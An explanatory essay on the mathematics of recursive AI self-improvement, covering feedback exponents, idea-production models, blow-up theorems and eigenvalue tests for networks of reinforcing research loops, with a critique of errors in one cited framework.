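# How algorithmic progress and reinvested compute, data and energy combine in AI self-improvement

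## What a feedback exponent is and why the value one matters

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Developers already use AI models to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train new models. This research raises algorithmic efficiency, so models need less computation to reach the same capability. Better algorithms and more computing hardware ("compute") together produce more capable models. Developers also earn money from capable models and spend it on chips, data, electricity and staff for the next generation.

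A loop like this may speed up, hold steady or fade. AI is progressing quickly, but investors are also adding money from outside the loop, so speed alone doesn't show how much the loop contributes. Economists and AI researchers therefore ask what would happen if the outside inputs stopped growing. They summarise the answer as the feedback exponent, which is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level already reached rises by one per cent, counting every path through the loop. The level's percentage growth rate rises by itself if the exponent is above one, stays constant if it equals one, and falls if it is less than one. Researchers disagree about how the paths combine into this number and how large it is.

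The original argument for an intelligence explosion did not use a feedback exponent. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion does not necessarily follow, because the improvements can shrink. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, the next manages 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines improve forever but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,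 arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck anywhere in the loop can prevent the explosion.

### Stocks, flows and elasticities

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the training methods a laboratory knows or the chips it owns. A flow is the amount added to a stock per unit of time, such as the improvements the laboratory's researchers find in a year. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is a stock. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so A doubles when the compute needed falls by half. The matching flow is Ȧ, the rate at which A changes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average.

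Effective compute is training compute (C_T) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). A laboratory that doubles A gets as much effective compute from its existing chips as it would have got from twice as many at the old efficiency. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year hardware computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of a little over 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. They warn that each factor is uncertain.

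The elasticity of Y to X, written ε(Y|X), is the percentage change in Y caused by a one per cent change in X while other inputs stay fixed. If Y = X^0.5, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling X raises Y by 41 per cent. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects. If one per cent more efficiency gives two per cent more capability, and one per cent more capability makes research 0.3 per cent faster, then the elasticity of research speed to efficiency, through capability, is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

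Capability, written I, is harder to pin down than the rest because it has no natural unit. Much recent work uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks, which allows comparisons between models released so far apart that the older tests no longer separate the newer models. The statistical method comes from educational testing. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* a model's expected score on a benchmark is

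1 / (1 + e^(−s(ECI − d))),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and s a slope. A model whose ECI equals d should score 50 per cent. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4, the expected score climbs from 25 per cent at an ECI of 140 to 72 per cent at 150. The fit uses benchmark scores and nothing about compute or release dates, so a researcher who later compares ECI with compute is not arguing in a circle.

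Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those values are arbitrary, and as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores shift slightly when Epoch refits the index to new results, and a developer can inflate a model's score by tuning the model to the benchmarks.

### The equation and its three regimes

The simplest model of a feedback loop has one equation:

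dI/dt = aI^p.

Here a sets the initial pace and p is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by I gives the growth rate, aI^(p−1), whose exponent changes sign at p = 1. If p is below one, the growth rate falls as I rises. If p equals one, the growth rate stays at a, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is above one, the growth rate rises with I, even though nothing outside the system has changed.

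Let capability start at 1 and a be 0.5 a year. The solution is I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)at]^(1/(1−p)) for any p other than 1, and I(t) = e^(at) for p = 1.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | diverges |

The doubling times explain the last column. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 1.17 years, and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before it. These times add up to exactly four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. Capability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

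Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) states the same condition in terms of inputs and outputs. If 200 units of input yield 20 units of output a year, and a tenth of the output becomes new input, inputs grow by 1% a year. If doubling the inputs to 400 also doubles the output to 40, growth stays at 1%. If output instead quadruples to 80, inputs grow by 2% a year, and by 4% after another such doubling. Human population growth accelerated in this way for a long time. The population took some 1,100 years to rise from about 200 million to 400 million, and about 40 years to rise from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

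Population did not become infinite, and the divergence in the table is likewise a property of the equation, not a forecast. It occurs only if a and p keep their values at every level of I, including levels far beyond those at which anyone has measured them. Each turn of the loop must also take less time than the last, but training runs and chip factories take time to finish, and some researchers think this delay matters as much as the exponents. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth well before any singularity and bend the curve into an S, but nobody knows where the bend lies. Forethought also treats accelerating growth as only one part of an S-curve.

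When the exponent is near one, its exact value also makes little difference over the next few years. With the same starting point and pace, capability after four years is 6.2 if p is 0.9, 7.4 if p is 1 and 9.3 if p is 1.1. Even when p is 1.1, the solution diverges only after 20 years. It would be hard to tell from a short record whether the exponent was slightly above or slightly below one, and how much a value slightly above one mattered in practice would depend on how long it stayed above one.

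### Ideas that get harder to find

Behind p lies a question about research: how does the stock of existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones? The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones. Earlier growth models implied that a larger research workforce would produce permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted them and proposed a modified model. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, it reads

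Ȧ = L^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of human researchers, λ is the elasticity of discovery to their number, and 1 − β is the self-feedback, ε(Ȧ|A).

Known methods help researchers find new ones, which raises the self-feedback, but researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, which lowers it. Dividing the flow of improvements by A gives the growth rate, L^λ/A^β. If β is above zero, which is the same as a self-feedback below one, a team of fixed size achieves a lower growth rate as A rises. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling A raises the flow of improvements by 41 per cent but lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent, because the larger flow adds to a stock twice the size. In this sense, ideas get harder to find even while researchers find more of them each year.

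Steady growth then requires a growing workforce. L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on outside parameters such as population growth. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that the self-feedback is well below one. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also indicate that it does not reach one unaided, although estimates of the return to research vary widely.

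AI adds a second path, because capability itself now does research. Higher efficiency raises capability, and capability speeds up the search for more efficiency. With human labour and compute fixed, Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for acceleration in A as

ε(Ȧ|A) + ε(Ȧ|I) × ε(I|A) > 1.

If the self-feedback is 0.5, the path through capability has to contribute more than 0.5.

Stating the condition for efficiency, A, rather than capability, I, also keeps it from depending on the choice of capability scale. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Measured in points, this growth is linear, so the percentage growth rate falls: 150 to 164 is a gain of 9.3 per cent, and 164 to 178 is a gain of 8.5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, and on that scale the same record is exponential growth at a constant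 rate. Fitting the one-line equation to the record would give p = 0 on the first scale and p = 1 on the second. Neither would be a true feedback exponent, because outside inputs were growing throughout. Efficiency has a natural unit, the compute saved, and stretching the capability scale raises ε(I|A) and lowers ε(Ȧ|I) in the same proportion, so their product does not change.

A decade before Jones, Ray Solomonoff, a researcher on machine learning, had already written down a loop that runs through hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a point at which AI machines match the whole community of computer scientists. Let R be total research effort, set to 1 at the start, x the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1, and s the yearly spending on AI machines. His two equations are Ṙ = sx and ẋ = kRx, with k chosen so that x doubles every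 four years while R stays at 1. Together they give

Ṙ = k(R² − 1)/2 + s.

Once R is large, the squared term dominates, so the exponent is two, and R becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive s. Solomonoff calculates that this takes between four and five years for s = 1, about 11 years for s = 0.1 and more than 21 years for s = 0.01.

In this model, money arrives from outside at a constant rate, and no machine earnings are reinvested in more machines. The feedback comes from the price of computing, because more research makes computing cheaper, and the same budget then adds more research effort each year. The second equation has ẋ proportional to x, a generous assumption that sets the self-feedback of hardware progress at exactly one. If the self-feedback is f instead, the exponent for R at large values falls to 2/(2 − f), or about 1.33 when f is one half. Diminishing returns therefore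 weaken Solomonoff's loop but don't stop it, as long as f stays above zero. He himself called the continued exponential fall in computing costs the critical assumption, and he took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He forecast more modest growth, by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years.

### Automation, acceleration and blow-up

"Recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" both have several meanings in this literature, and switching between them causes much confusion. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. This definition concerns who can do the work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.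 The rating is evidence about what the model can do in research, but it does not establish the feedback exponent's value. A fully automated laboratory with an exponent of 0.8 might jump to a much higher speed when AI took over the research, but its growth rate would decline from then on.

Self-sustaining acceleration means a growth rate that rises even though no outside input grows. An observed speed-up is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came into use. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, so the speed-up cannot show what the loop would do with constant inputs. The score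 has also risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, which looks more like a single increase in pace than a pace that keeps rising.

Finite-time blow-up is a stronger claim than accelerating growth, because a growth rate can rise forever without a blow-up. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for blow-up, while Forethought uses the phrase for any rapid and accelerating progress. If capability I starts above 1 and follows dI/dt = aI ln I, the exponent always exceeds one but falls towards it as I grows, and capability is finite at every date. More plausibly, the exponent would exceed one for a while and then drop below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For instance, AI might quickly improve the low-level programs that run on the chips. If those programs already use half of what the hardware can deliver, their speed can at most double,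 and progress is then limited by the parts of training that AI has not learned to improve.

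## The view that every channel adds to one exponent

The simplest way to combine the channels is to give each a number and add the numbers. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) do this for algorithms, compute, data and energy in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. Their total, p_tot, is a feedback exponent for capability. They look for the conditions under which it would produce a "singularity", by which they chiefly mean a finite-time blow-up.

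### From one equation to five terms

Jafari and colleagues start with separate rounds of development. In each round the present capability, together with the available compute, data, energy and capital, determines the next level of capability. They then let the time between rounds shrink to zero, which turns the rounds into a continuous equation:

dI/dt = Φ(I) × Z, with Z = C^α D^β E^α̃ η(I)^γ.

The left-hand side is the pace of improvement. Z is effective effort, the useful work that goes into improving the system, and Φ(I) is the gain in capability per unit of effort at the current capability level, I. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is written here as η(I), a function of capability. The exponents α, β, α̃ and γ are the elasticities of the pace with respect to compute, data, energy and efficiency. The first formula for Z leaves out energy, which is added later with the exponent α̃.

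The equation makes some strong assumptions. The inputs multiply, so ten per cent more compute speeds up improvement by the same percentage whether data is plentiful or scarce. Compute is a single quantity, not divided among training, experiments and serving. It also sets the rate of improvement, so a laboratory with a fixed set of chips keeps improving forever. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, training compute instead helps to set the level of capability. Finally, efficiency depends only on present capability, so a jump in capability raises it at once. Jones instead treats efficiency as a stock that reflects all past research.

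Because the inputs multiply, their percentage changes add. Taking logarithms gives

ln(dI/dt) = ln Φ(I) + γ ln η(I) + α ln C + β ln D + α̃ ln E,

and the feedback exponent is the change in the left-hand side for each unit of change in ln I. Suppose, then, that capability rises by one per cent. At high levels of capability Φ(I) grows roughly like I^q, so the pace rises by q per cent even if effort stays the same. Efficiency grows roughly like I^ξ, so it rises by ξ per cent, and each of those per cents adds γ per cent to the pace. This path contributes γξ.

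The other paths run through resources. A more capable system earns or attracts more money, which the developer spends on chips, and compute rises by u_C per cent. Each per cent of compute adds α per cent to the pace, so the contribution is αu_C. The number u_C is the resource response of compute, and u_D and u_E are the responses of data and energy. Adding all the contributions gives

p_tot = q + γξ + αu_C + βu_D + α̃u_E.

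The algorithmic part, q + γξ, is the exponent that remains when compute, data and energy are held fixed. If it is above one, capability blows up in this model without any reinvestment. The rest of p_tot is the reinvestment part, which includes only resource growth caused by capability. Doubling a laboratory's compute for an unrelated reason multiplies the pace by 2^α but does not change p_tot. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates pace from feedback more sharply by treating compute and spending as part of the baseline in its basic model, so more of either can speed up progress without moving the threshold.

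Jafari and colleagues also assume that Φ never falls as capability rises, so q cannot be negative. Ideas can still get harder to find in Jones's sense, because percentage growth falls whenever the total is below one. But the model excludes the case in which easy improvements run out so quickly that fixed effort yields ever smaller absolute gains.

### An invented example, and a correction for diminishing returns

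The values in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column corrects for diminishing returns, using ρ = 0.2.

| Term | Path from capability back to the pace | Value | With ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | more gain from the same effort | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| γξ | better algorithms | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| αu_C | more compute | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| βu_D | more data | 0.06 | 0.048 |
| α̃u_E | more energy | 0.04 | 0.032 |
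| p_tot | all paths together | 0.98 | 0.824 |

Before the correction, the algorithmic part is 0.70 and the reinvestment part is 0.28. Neither would come close to sustaining acceleration alone, but together they total 0.98, just short of one. At that total, a tenfold rise in capability lowers the percentage growth rate by only about 4.5 per cent, compared with a third at a total of 0.824.

The correction reflects a familiar fact about training, which is that extra effort reduces a model's errors by less and less. Jafari and colleagues describe this with a learning curve, which relates expected loss, a measure of the model's errors, to the effort Z. The parameter ρ lies between zero and one, and a higher value means that the curve flattens sooner. In their result the pace is proportional to Z^(1−ρ) instead of Z, so every exponent inside Z shrinks by the same factor. The effective exponent of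 compute, for example, is (1 − ρ)α. Since q belongs to Φ and not to Z, it keeps its full value, and the condition for blow-up becomes

q + (1 − ρ)(γξ + αu_C + βu_D + α̃u_E) > 1.

The correction has no effect when ρ is zero, and it removes algorithms and resources when ρ is one, leaving only q. In the example, the four terms inside the bracket add up to 0.78. They would need to exceed 0.8 without the correction and 1.0 with it, so even a modest ρ increases the shortfall from 0.02 to 0.22.

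However, the factor 1 − ρ does not follow from the paper's own curve. The paper assumes that the curve's slope falls like Z^(−ρ−1) and that effort grows at a steady percentage rate, which makes dZ/dt proportional to Z. The pace is proportional to the slope multiplied by dZ/dt, so it should vary as Z^(−ρ−1) × Z = Z^(−ρ). The paper instead gives Z^(1−ρ), which has one power of Z too many. With the paper's curve, the factor would be −ρ, the example would total 0.044, and a higher level of effort would go with slower progress.

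A slope that falls like Z^(−ρ) gives the factor 1 − ρ. But a curve with that slope can describe only a limited range of effort, because the predicted loss would eventually drop below zero, which is a problem for a theory about very high capability. It is safer to treat 1 − ρ as an assumed discount whose size would have to be estimated from data.

### When the total leads to blow-up

Two theorems connect the exponent to the fate of the system. In the blow-up theorem, Jafari and colleagues suppose that dI/dt is at least aI^p, where a is a positive constant and p is greater than one. Capability then becomes infinite no later than

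T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)).

The proof uses the quantity I^(1−p), which is positive as long as capability is finite and approaches zero as capability grows. Its rate of change is −(p − 1)I^(−p) × dI/dt, so under the assumption it falls by at least (p − 1)a per year. Since it starts at I(0)^(1−p), it reaches zero by the date T, at which point capability is infinite. With p = 1.5, a = 0.5 and a starting level of 1, the formula gives a T of four years, which is when the solution for p = 1.5 diverged in the earlier table.

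The paper also covers the case in which the inequality holds only above some level I₁ and capability starts below it. Its time limit for this case is negative, so it cannot be right. The correct limit is the formula above with I₁ in place of I(0), plus the time needed to reach I₁. The paper's assumptions do not guarantee that capability reaches I₁, so this would have to be shown separately.

The companion theorem rules blow-up out. Suppose that dI/dt is at most a(t)I^p, where p is one or less and the multiplier a(t) stays bounded. Dividing by I^p and integrating from the start to date t gives

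∫ ds/s^p (from I(0) to I(t)) ≤ ∫ a(τ) dτ (from 0 to t).

The right-hand side is finite at every finite date. If capability were infinite at one of those dates, the left-hand side would be infinite too, because the area under 1/s^p grows without limit as s increases when p is one or less. Capability is therefore finite at every finite date, although it may grow very large.

Both proofs rest on an idea that W. F. Osgood published in 1898, as *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) recounts. If the pace of growth depends only on the level, so that dI/dt = F(I), then 1/F(s) is the time the system needs to gain one unit of capability at level s. The blow-up date is the sum of these times over all levels from I(0) to infinity, a standard result restated in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026). If the sum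 is infinite, there is no blow-up date.

Osgood's original criterion does not work when the multiplier changes over time. *On the Distribution of Explosion Time of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2013) gives an extended version for equations of the form dI/dt = a(t)b(I), where I is capability and a(t) is the multiplier. Capability blows up if the integral of 1/b over all higher levels is smaller than the integral of a over all future time.

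Capability can therefore level off even with an exponent above one if the multiplier fades. Suppose p = 1.5 and the starting level is again 1, but the multiplier decays as 0.5e^(−0.5t), perhaps because outside funding is shrinking. The integral over capability is 2, but the integral over time reaches only 1, so capability levels off at 4. The blow-up theorem rules out this case by assuming a constant multiplier.

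The exponent also doesn't determine whether capability blows up when it tends to exactly one. Jafari and colleagues allow Φ and η to differ from exact power laws by factors that change very slowly, such as a logarithm, because these don't affect the exponent in the limit. But when that limit is one, the outcome depends on these factors. Capability never blows up in the earlier example, where dI/dt is proportional to I ln I, but it does if dI/dt is proportional to I(ln I)², even though the exponent tends to one in both cases. Applying the blow-up theorem safely requires an exponent that stays above one by some fixed margin.

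If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, capability is finite after any number of rounds, however large the gains. Ord (2026) finds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot become singular unless the time needed to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. Jafari and colleagues assume this condition when they replace separate rounds with continuous time at the start.

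### What speaks for adding the channels

Two researchers who disagree about the total can compare the formula's five terms to find the source of the disagreement. The formula also helps them avoid the common mistake of testing each channel separately and dismissing the loop because no single channel is strong enough. In the example, the largest term is 0.50, but the total is nearly one.

The effect of changing one channel is also easy to calculate. If α is 0.3 and u_C is 0.6, compute contributes the 0.18 in the table. Raising u_C to 0.7, so that a one per cent gain in capability brings in 0.7 per cent more compute, adds 0.03 and lifts the uncorrected total from 0.98 to 1.01. If the algorithmic part is 0.7, reinvestment has to contribute more than 0.3 for the total to exceed 1, whichever resource it comes through.

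Cunningham and colleagues similarly add the path through capability to the self-feedback of efficiency. The term αu_C has a similar form to their path through capability, because it multiplies the effect of capability on compute by the effect of compute on the pace. The two groups use rather different equations but agree that parallel paths add, at least in simple cases.

Each term could also be measured in principle. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the exponents from the slopes of logged data on power, bandwidth, compute and benchmark scores. That would make the claim of an approaching blow-up refutable, unlike many informal arguments about it. But they fit no data themselves and give no estimate of q, γξ, ρ or any resource response, and their case studies are algebraic. The paper therefore shows how to add the terms but gives no evidence on whether the total is above or below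 one.

The abstract gives a much simpler condition, in which blow-up is possible only if α + γ is greater than one. This does not match the formula in the body of the paper. If α and γ are both 0.6, they add up to 1.2, but p_tot is only 0.5 when q is 0.2, ξ is 0.5 and resources do not respond to capability. If α is 0.3 and γ is 0.5, they add up to only 0.8, but a q of 0.4 and a ξ of 1.4 give an algorithmic part of 1.1 even without reinvestment. An elasticity measures how much an input matters, but the loop's strength also depends on how much that input grows when capability grows.

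### Capital in place of capability

The same confusion returns in a more serious form when Jafari and colleagues turn to the economics of reinvestment. In a later theorem they replace u_C with v_C, the percentage by which compute grows when capital grows by one per cent, and they do the same for data and energy. The two quantities are related by

u_C = v_C × (d log K / d log I).

The sum leaves out the last factor, the response of capital to capability. It still includes the chips that capital can buy, but not any capital that better AI brings in, so it no longer describes a closed loop.

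In the invented example, suppose that all three resources grow in step with capital, so that each v is one, and that capital grows by 0.6 per cent when capability grows by one per cent. The reinvestment part of 0.28 is then 0.6 times the sum of α, β and α̃, so that sum must be about 0.47. The later formula adds the whole 0.47 to the algorithmic part of 0.70 and gives 1.17, but the correct total is still 0.98. If better AI brought in no capital, the correct total would be 0.70, and the later formula would still give 1.17.

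Leaving out the factor can also make the reinvestment part too small, as it would if capital grew by 1.5 per cent for every one per cent of capability. It would also make the answer depend on the choice of capability scale, since rescaling capability changes q + γξ but not the responses to capital.

The problem is clearer in another part of the same theorem. Jafari and colleagues assume that lenders limit a developer's borrowing and that outside finance has a cost, and conclude that capital can grow at most exponentially in the long run. Compute, data and energy cannot outgrow capital in their model, so they too grow at most exponentially. Yet Jafari and colleagues allow a finite-time blow-up if the sum with v is greater than one.

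In the example, with each v equal to one, the pace of improvement is proportional to I^0.7 × K^0.47. If capital grows exponentially at a steady rate, capability settles into steady exponential growth at about 1.56 times that rate. It does not become infinite at a finite date, even though the later formula gives a total of 1.17. Capital then grows by only 0.64 per cent for each per cent of growth in capability, so the reinvestment part is 0.47 × 0.64, or 0.30. Adding the algorithmic part of 0.7 gives the correct total of 1.00, which is what steady exponential growth requires. With capital limited in this way, capability could become infinite at a finite date only if the algorithmic part were above one.

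### Infinite capital and an exponent of one

Jafari and colleagues make a different mistake in a case study they label A2. They assume that capital grows through reinvestment according to dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK, where r is the rate of reinvestment, δ is depreciation and ζ is greater than one. Capital then becomes infinite at a finite date, T_K. Compute keeps up with capital, but they count it in the multiplier, a(t), instead of the exponent, p. The pace of improvement is at least a(t)I^p, where a(t) grows with capital and p is now only the algorithmic part, q + γξ. They conclude that if p is one or less, capability may grow faster than any fixed exponential but does not blow up.

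The case p = 1 is easy to check. If dI/dt = a(t)I, the solution is

I(t) = I(0) exp(∫ a(τ) dτ), with the integral from 0 to t.

The paper states that this integral is infinite when t reaches T_K. Capability must then also be infinite at T_K, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Lowering p below one does not remove the contradiction, because the solution is then I^(1−p) = I(0)^(1−p) + (1 − p) ∫ a(τ) dτ, which also becomes infinite if the integral does.

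Their argument fails because the theorem that rules out blow-up requires a bounded multiplier, and here the multiplier grows without limit before T_K. They reason that the inequality behind the theorem "cannot force blow-up", which is true because it gives only an upper limit on capability. But once that upper limit becomes infinite, it no longer shows that capability stays finite. Here the equation also gives a lower limit, which also becomes infinite.

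The claim about the integral is too general. Near T_K, capital grows like (T_K − t)^(−1/(ζ−1)). If compute grows in proportion to capital and is the only resource that matters, the integral of the multiplier is infinite only when compute's effective exponent is at least ζ − 1. For ζ = 1.5, that means at least 0.5. If the exponent were 0.2, capability with p = 1 would still be finite when capital became infinite, and the conclusion of A2 would hold up to that date.

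Even this calculation overstates how fast compute grows. In the model, developers build up compute by spending capital, so compute lags further and further behind capital as capital shoots upwards near T_K. For ζ = 1.5, compute's effective exponent would then have to be at least 1, not 0.5, for capability to blow up too. Whether capability blows up along with capital therefore depends on ζ and on compute's effective exponent, and the condition p ≤ 1 is not enough to determine it.

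Nobody expects infinite capital in practice. The capital equation in A2 does not contain capability, so any blow-up in this case would come from finance, not from AI improving itself. The example still shows why it matters where each resource is counted. The threshold of one applies to the whole sum if compute is in the exponent, through u_C, but only to the algorithmic part if compute is in the multiplier, and then only as long as the multiplier stays bounded.

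The resource responses are harder to determine than the formula suggests. Jafari and colleagues define u_C as the limit of compute's response as capability grows. But compute is a stock that developers build up over years, so its response depends on how both compute and capability have been growing. In the example with exponential capital, the response was 0.64. With constant capital and the same values of q, γξ and α, it would have been zero. Cunningham and colleagues restrict the simple sum to models in which only algorithmic efficiency accumulates. When compute and data also accumulate, they calculate the growth of all the stocks together.

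## The view that the loops must be solved together as a network

Algorithms, chips and data all accumulate, and each can speed up the growth of the others. Studying them one at a time would be misleading, because two that would each slow down alone may keep each other accelerating. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats research as a network of sectors in which progress in one, such as chip design, makes research in another, such as software, more productive. Cunningham and colleagues build on its result to model AI development.

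Cunningham and colleagues draw the network as a diagram in which arrows run from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The strengths of the loops can be added together as long as efficiency is the only stock, with training compute fixed and capability adjusting immediately when efficiency changes.

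If capability also brings in money for chips, the stock of chips becomes a second stock that takes years to build up. Its growth depends on its own past as well as on present capability, so a loop that runs through it can't simply be added to the other loops.

### Two stocks that sustain each other

This example has two stocks, software efficiency and hardware efficiency, with invented elasticities. Each has a self-effect of 0.5, so one per cent more of the stock raises the flow into it by 0.5 per cent. Each also has a cross-effect of 0.6 on the other, so one per cent more software efficiency raises the flow of hardware improvements by 0.6 per cent, and vice versa. Neither stock could sustain its growth rate alone, because its self-effect is below one.

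If both stocks rise by one per cent, each flow rises by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent. This is more than the rise in the stock it feeds, so both growth rates go up. If the cross-effects were 0.4 instead of 0.6, each flow would rise by only 0.9 per cent and both growth rates would go down.

The numbers 1.1 and 0.9 are eigenvalues. The four elasticities form a grid, the feedback matrix, with a row for each flow and a column for each stock. The matrix converts percentage changes in the stocks into percentage changes in the flows. This usually alters their proportions. A rise of one per cent in software alone, for example, raises the two flows by 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. When the proportions stay the same, the factor that scales the changes is an eigenvalue. Equal rises in both stocks keep their proportions, and the factor is 1.1.

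This matrix has a second eigenvalue, −0.1, which corresponds to a rise in one stock and an equal fall in the other. The larger eigenvalue, 1.1, is called dominant, and it sets the eventual growth rate from almost any starting point. Applying the matrix again to the changes of 0.5 and 0.6 gives 0.61 and 0.60, then 0.665 and 0.666. After a few rounds the two numbers are practically equal and grow by ten per cent each time. Cunningham and colleagues report that, with several stocks, Davidson and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration by checking whether the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one.

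Following growth rates round the loop gives the same answer. If software efficiency grows by one per cent a year, hardware efficiency settles at a growth rate of 0.6 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2 per cent, where its flow and its stock grow equally fast. That hardware growth can support software growth of 1.44 per cent, which is more than the original one per cent, so growth speeds up. With cross-effects of 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.64 per cent, so growth slows. Simple addition gives the wrong answer when the cross-effects are 0.6. Multiplying them together and adding the result, 0.36, to software's self-effect of 0.5 gives 0.86, which is less than one and so implies a slowdown. That sum leaves out hardware's self-feedback, which amplifies every effect that passes through hardware.

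For two stocks with self-effects f₁ and f₂ below one and cross-effects b and c, the eigenvalue test reduces to

b × c > (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

Each factor on the right is a gap, the amount by which a stock falls short of sustaining itself. In the example, the gaps multiply to 0.25, which is less than 0.36 but more than 0.16. Only the product of the cross-effects matters for the test, so 0.9 and 0.4 pass by the same margin as 0.6 and 0.6. If either cross-effect is zero, there is no loop between the stocks.

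How quickly these effects become visible depends on how far the eigenvalue is from one. Suppose both stocks start with a continuous growth rate of 50 per cent a year.

| Each cross-effect | Dominant eigenvalue | Growth rate after 10 years | Growth rate after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 100% | infinite |

The stocks may also start out of balance. If software grows by 50 per cent a year and hardware by 10 per cent, software's growth rate falls at first, even with an eigenvalue of 1.1, because hardware is growing too slowly to sustain it. Hardware's growth rate rises in the meantime, and software's later recovers. A few years of slowing progress in one stock would therefore be weak evidence against acceleration in the whole network.

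The infinity in the last row depends on constant elasticities and on improvements that take effect immediately. Ord argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two stocks inside a single laboratory, training efficiency and inference efficiency. Greater training efficiency produces more capable models from the same chips, while greater inference efficiency lets the laboratory run more copies of a model on those chips. A more capable model can find ways to run models with less compute, and the extra copies can look for better training methods. This loop could make the laboratory's progress accelerate even if the loop through capability alone were too weak to do so.

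Their evidence suggests it is weak at present. In an experiment they cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements at low cost early on, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than human researchers' progress did. More copies of the same agent may therefore add little to training research. However, the experiment tested only one optimisation task, and later agents may keep finding improvements for longer.

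The same arithmetic applies to organisations. Burtsev extends a model of recursive improvement to several research groups and finds that sharing improvements can make the groups self-amplifying together even when none is on its own. A company that measured only its own loop could miss this combined effect.

### The loops that run through income

Money enters the network as another set of arrows. In the fullest model of Cunningham and colleagues, capability raises income (Y), which pays for training compute (C_T), data (D), compute for experiments (C_X) and inference compute for AI researchers (C_N). Income can stand for a country's output or for one company's revenue. There are five stocks, counting algorithmic efficiency, but the eigenvalue test simplifies to a sum of three parts. Writing G for the gap 1 − ε(Ȧ|A), acceleration requires

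ε(Ȧ|I) ε(I|A) / G + ε(Y|I) (ε(I|C_T) + ε(I|D)) + ε(Y|I) ε(I|A) (ε(Ȧ|C_X) + ε(Ȧ|C_N)) / G > 1.

The first term is the core loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find better algorithms. The second term covers income spent on training compute and data, which raise capability directly. The third term covers income spent on research compute, which raises capability only after researchers have used it to develop better algorithms. None of the terms covers energy separately.

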